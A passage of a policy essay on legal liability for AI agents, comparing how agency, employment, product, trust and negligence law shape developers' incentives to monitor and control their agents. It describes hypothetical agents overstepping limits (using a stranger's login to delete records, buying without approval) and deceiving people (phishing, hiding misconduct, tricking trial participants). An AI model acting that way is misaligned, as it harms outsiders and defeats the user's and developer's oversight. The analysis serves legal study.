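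American internet law had this problem in the 1990s. The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *AI and Liability* (2026) that a phone company is not liable for what its callers say, but a newspaper is liable for the words it chooses to print. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an online service, more like a bookshop than a publisher, because it had not reviewed a newsletter that it carried. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened its users' posts. These rulings gave services a reason not to moderate. Congress removed that reason a year later with Section 230, which protects online services from liability for most of what their users post and for removing objectionable material in good faith.

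Lawyers are now giving comparable advice about AI agents. After the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity's users, not the company, had accessed Amazon, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised operators of AI agents to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their tools visit. It also told businesses to ask who ultimately controls what the tool does. Ropes & Gray gave similar advice under the heading "Architecture Matters".

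Neither firm advises developers to stop monitoring, and Perplexity won even though its servers received screenshots and chose each step. But a provider whose own servers contact a website can record and block every request, while one that leaves this to the user's browser has to rely on software on the user's computer to do so. A company that wants to argue that the user was in control also has a reason to keep less control for itself. So far, the evidence only shows what lawyers recommend, and developers may not have acted on it.

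Liability for what an AI system knew could have a similar effect. Ramakrishnan describes a user who reveals suicidal thoughts to one of a developer's chatbots and, a week later, asks another for the heights of tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot does not seem careless, because it never saw the first conversation. If the developer is liable only when an individual chatbot is careless, it faces less legal risk when its systems do not share warnings. The same would be true if one AI agent noticed that a login belonged to a stranger and another agent used that login.

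The employment test only partly removes the incentive for developers to give up control of their agents. It counts an employer's *right* to control a worker, even if the employer never uses that right. A developer therefore gains nothing by leaving its controls unused, though it may still gain by not building them. Courts would do better to consider what control the developer could have had at reasonable cost.

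### What each body of law rewards

**Agency law** gives a provider little reason to prevent Event A if the AI agent is Ada's tool. Ada owes the seller, and under a $360 liability cap the provider would pay about 2% of her $16,000 overspend. The provider might still add a spending limit to attract customers.

If the provider were Ada's legal agent, it would itself be in breach when the AI agent went beyond her instructions. The provider would have more reason to set narrow permissions, keep records and have the AI agent stop when an instruction was unclear, though a liability cap could still limit what it paid. It would also have a reason to avoid becoming her legal agent. For instance, it might make her approve every step so that the decisions looked like hers, but such frequent requests would probably do little to improve oversight.

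**Employment law** gives whoever counts as the employer a reason to use any precaution that works, without having to convince a court that it was reasonable. But because liability depends on whether the AI agent behaved badly, the law gives too little reason to use some good precautions. Ramakrishnan compares two ways a developer can keep criminals from using a model's hacking skills: training the model to refuse suspicious requests, or verifying people's identities before giving them access to a less restricted version. Training does more to make the model look careful, even if identity checks would prevent more attacks.

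Employment law also gives developers a reason to publish their models' weights. Once somebody else runs the model, it no longer acts for the developer, so the developer is no longer vicariously liable for it. But the developer also loses the ability to keep logs, install updates or shut the model down.

**Product liability** encourages developers to build in safeguards before release, such as narrow default permissions and an approval step for deletions. It can also encourage updates, especially in the EU, where a manufacturer that can still update its software is liable for failing to fix a dangerous flaw. But that duty also gives manufacturers a reason to give up the ability to update, which would reduce their control. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later fix to prove that the earlier version was defective, which removes one reason to delay repairs.

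Product liability fits human supervision less well. If a developer employs too few people to review suspicious activity, the failure is in how it runs its business and not obviously in the product's design. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a separate model that checks the output of all the developer's other models. If this monitoring model misses a cyberattack, a court might have to decide whether it was part of the product. Product liability also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, like those that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests.

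Product liability also doesn't always put outsiders first. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser maker after someone made a bomb from its product, because the claimants could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, Ada might be happy with an AI agent that deletes a supplier's records to get her paper.

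**Trust law**, or a statutory duty of loyalty modelled on it, would give the provider in Event C a reason to test for favouritism before release. For example, the provider could offer the AI agent the same paper from two sellers a thousand times, with only one seller paying commission. The provider would also need to keep accounts that users could read, but it would have no new reason to protect Ada's supplier.

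**Negligence** covers the widest range of precautions because a court can consider all of the developer's conduct, including internal experiments: how it tested the model, what it allowed the AI agent to do, who monitored the agent and how quickly they could shut it down. But a careful developer is not liable for the failures that still occur. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental AI agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs without a *Washington Post* reporter's approval, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against this. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) uses the incident to show that harm can occur without gross carelessness.

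The rule on pure economic loss is a bigger weakness. If the supplier in Event B cannot claim for its records, the developer pays none of that $60,000 and has no legal incentive to prevent the deletion. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to economic harm when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. Using a stranger's login to delete files would probably qualify. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from such a clear malfunction, so the supplier would not need an expert to identify the missing precaution. The developer could still try to prove that it had been careful, so it would still have a reason to take care.

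| Body of law | Rewards before release | Rewards in use | May discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Clear limits on what the AI agent may buy | Approval steps; records of instructions | Accepting responsibility for the user's decisions |
| Employment | Training against harmful conduct | Monitoring and shutdown, if the company is the employer anyway | Building controls that would make it the employer |
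| Product liability | Safe design and default permissions | Updates, especially in the EU | Keeping the ability to update |
| Trusts | Tests for favouritism | Accounts that users can inspect | Putting outsiders' interests above the user's |
| Negligence | Testing and planning for foreseeable misuse | Any reasonable precaution, including human review | Recording evidence of known risks |

### Logs and incident reports

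Suppose the developer spends $4 million on monitoring, and the remaining $12 million of harm consists of 200 deletions at $60,000 each. If one victim in ten can work out which company's AI agent was responsible, the developer pays $1.2 million. If it told every victim, it could owe the full $12 million. The law therefore gives it a strong reason to say nothing, because telling them could cost it another $10.8 million a year.

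Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have long faced the same temptation and have also had reasons not to test their products. Test results can help a victim prove what caused the harm and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the danger.

Negligence law can penalize developers for not learning what risks their agents pose. Mukherjee and Chang regard a failure to test an AI system by attacking it as strong evidence of carelessness. But they also note that the system's own risk assessments could give a claimant the probabilities and losses needed for Learned Hand's formula. A developer must therefore weigh the danger of having no records against the danger that its records will help prove a claim against it.

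Strict liability can still give developers a reason to give up control of their models. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that runs its model on its own servers, where it can log each request, with one that publishes the weights. If an attacker uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was used, and the developer may avoid liability. Under negligence, the developer who publishes also risks a jury finding that decision careless.

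Yao suggests that courts could hold missing logs against the company that controlled them. Ramakrishnan proposes that legislatures authorize extra damages when a developer has failed to look for or disclose the harm. He doesn't set an amount, but in the example above, a developer would gain nothing by staying silent if damages were ten times the normal amount, because a one-in-ten chance of paying $600,000 equals, on average, paying $60,000 every time. Even so, he concludes that frontier developers need regulation before harm occurs, including independent reviewers with the power to check their work.

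### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has yet measured how liability changes the way developers supervise AI agents, but economists have studied other industries.

The closest evidence on companies that cannot pay for the damage they cause comes from Texas oil and gas. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examined a rule that made producers buy bonds to cover environmental damage if they went bankrupt. About 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest did not change theirs. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

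This supports compulsory insurance for AI agents, though some small companies would close. Insurers would find it harder to set prices than the sellers of bonds in Texas, because they have little experience with AI agents and an update can change the product.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) gives the other side more support. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued the large companies that had supplied its materials. Several suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that after the lawsuits, implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Patenting of the materials did not change noticeably.

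A developer that sells access to its model is in a similar position to those suppliers, because victims may sue it when a small provider has no money. But the developer is less likely to leave the market, because AI agents are a large part of what the leading developers sell, while implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

The amount of liability also matters. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more innovation, plausibly because firms invested in safer products, and only very high costs were associated with less. This suggests that liability neither always helps nor always hurts innovation, but it doesn't show what level would be too high for AI.

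Liability can also encourage precautions that don't make anyone safer. *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, uses the fact that active-duty American soldiers cannot sue military hospitals for negligent treatment, while their families can. It found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, without measurable harm to patients. An AI developer worried about liability might similarly make its agent ask the user to approve every click. But professional standards and licensing restrain doctors even when nobody can sue, and AI developers have no close equivalent.

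Lawsuits can uncover problems as well as hide them. Ramakrishnan cites research in which the investigations of private litigants helped to start car recalls.

### Weil's case for stronger liability

Like the economic model, Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) starts from the premise that developers create risks for outsiders and do not bear the cost. Weil argues that making developers pay would correct this directly. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), he adds that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle that question before writing rules, but a developer that thinks its system is safe can release it and expect to pay little.

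Weil prefers strict liability because negligence liability encourages only well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so developers also need a reason to look for new methods.

Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user was careful, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Under Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, the developer would be liable if the conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

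In 2026 four Rhode Island representatives introduced a House bill on liability for injuries from AI, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). The bill covers only harm to people who were not using the system, and a developer could escape liability by showing that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same task. On 26 March a committee recommended holding the bill for further study (BillTrack50, 2026).

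A rule like Senate Bill 358 might make developers more open with the companies they supply. If a developer warned Ada's provider that its model sometimes uses logins it finds, the provider could foresee Event B, and the developer would no longer be liable under this rule. The provider would then have a good reason to act on the warning.

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI agent running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Suppose also that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, more than any developer could pay. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 people harmed, it would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

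The calculation produces an award 200 times the actual loss. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and courts normally require malice or recklessness before granting them. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and concedes that the method fails if catastrophes come without near misses. A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%, and an estimate of 0.4% would double the award. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, because they make them before anything has gone wrong.

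Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk. Of Weil's proposals, this one has the best support from other industries, given what happened in Texas.

Ramakrishnan, like Herbosch, objects that strict liability ignores benefits the developer cannot charge for. If a user asks for code that could help a hacker, a strictly liable developer has a reason to refuse, even if most people who ask for it are honest. Weil would use subsidies to reward those wider benefits, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not make the developer more willing to answer that particular request. The objection is convincing for misuse by users but much weaker in Event B, because nobody benefits when an AI agent deletes a stranger's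 records.

### The case for limits

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from civil suits over errors by AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use to serve clients, unless the developer was reckless. In return, a developer would have to publish its model's specification and a summary of its tests and limitations, and keep its documentation of known failures up to date.

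The bill makes sense where a professional reads the AI's advice before acting on it. A doctor can reject a bad diagnosis, and the published documents would help the doctor know when to be suspicious. The bill makes less sense for an AI agent that sends an order or deletes a file before the professional sees anything. The duty to document *known* failures also gives developers a reason not to look for more. Ada is not a licensed professional, so the bill would not affect her case.

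California's SB 813 proposed shielding developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party safety standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

Other critics oppose new liability but do not propose immunity. *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (Solowey 2024), a commentary by an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposed the securities bill that Senators Kennedy and Warner proposed in 2023. Solowey argued that negligence depends on whether it would have made sense for the defendant to prevent the harm, and that a bill weakening the state-of-mind requirements would hold toolmakers responsible for what their users do. In the economic model, liability does not reduce a harm that the developer can do nothing about, however much the developer has to pay. But the developer in Event B could have trained its model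 not to use stray logins, and Ada never chose to break the law.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that innovative technologies have often had limited exposure to lawsuits, citing Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and social media as examples. The list is selective, since cars and aircraft also developed quickly while their makers faced lawsuits. Some of the listed technologies also had other protections for victims. American law requires rocket launch companies to insure against harm to outsiders, and the government compensates people for some vaccine injuries.

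Childhood vaccines are a better precedent for limits on liability. In 1986, Congress shielded their makers from most lawsuits and created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that pays injured people without requiring proof of fault. According to research cited by Ramakrishnan, the shield revived the vaccine market. Haykel calls this kind of fund a "net", liability a "stick", and immunity in return for audits and disclosure a "carrot". However, vaccine makers must satisfy a regulator before they sell anything, so they have a strong reason to test their products even when few people can sue.

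Immunity can encourage monitoring if developers receive it only when they monitor. Suppose the developer in the first example must pay for all of the harm if it does not monitor its AI agents, but only 10% if it spends at least $4 million on monitoring. It then pays $30 million without monitoring and $5.2 million with it, so it monitors. Victims still suffer $12 million of harm and recover only $1.2 million from the developer. A fund could pay them the other $10.8 million, and developers would still have a reason to prevent accidents if those with more accidents had to contribute more.
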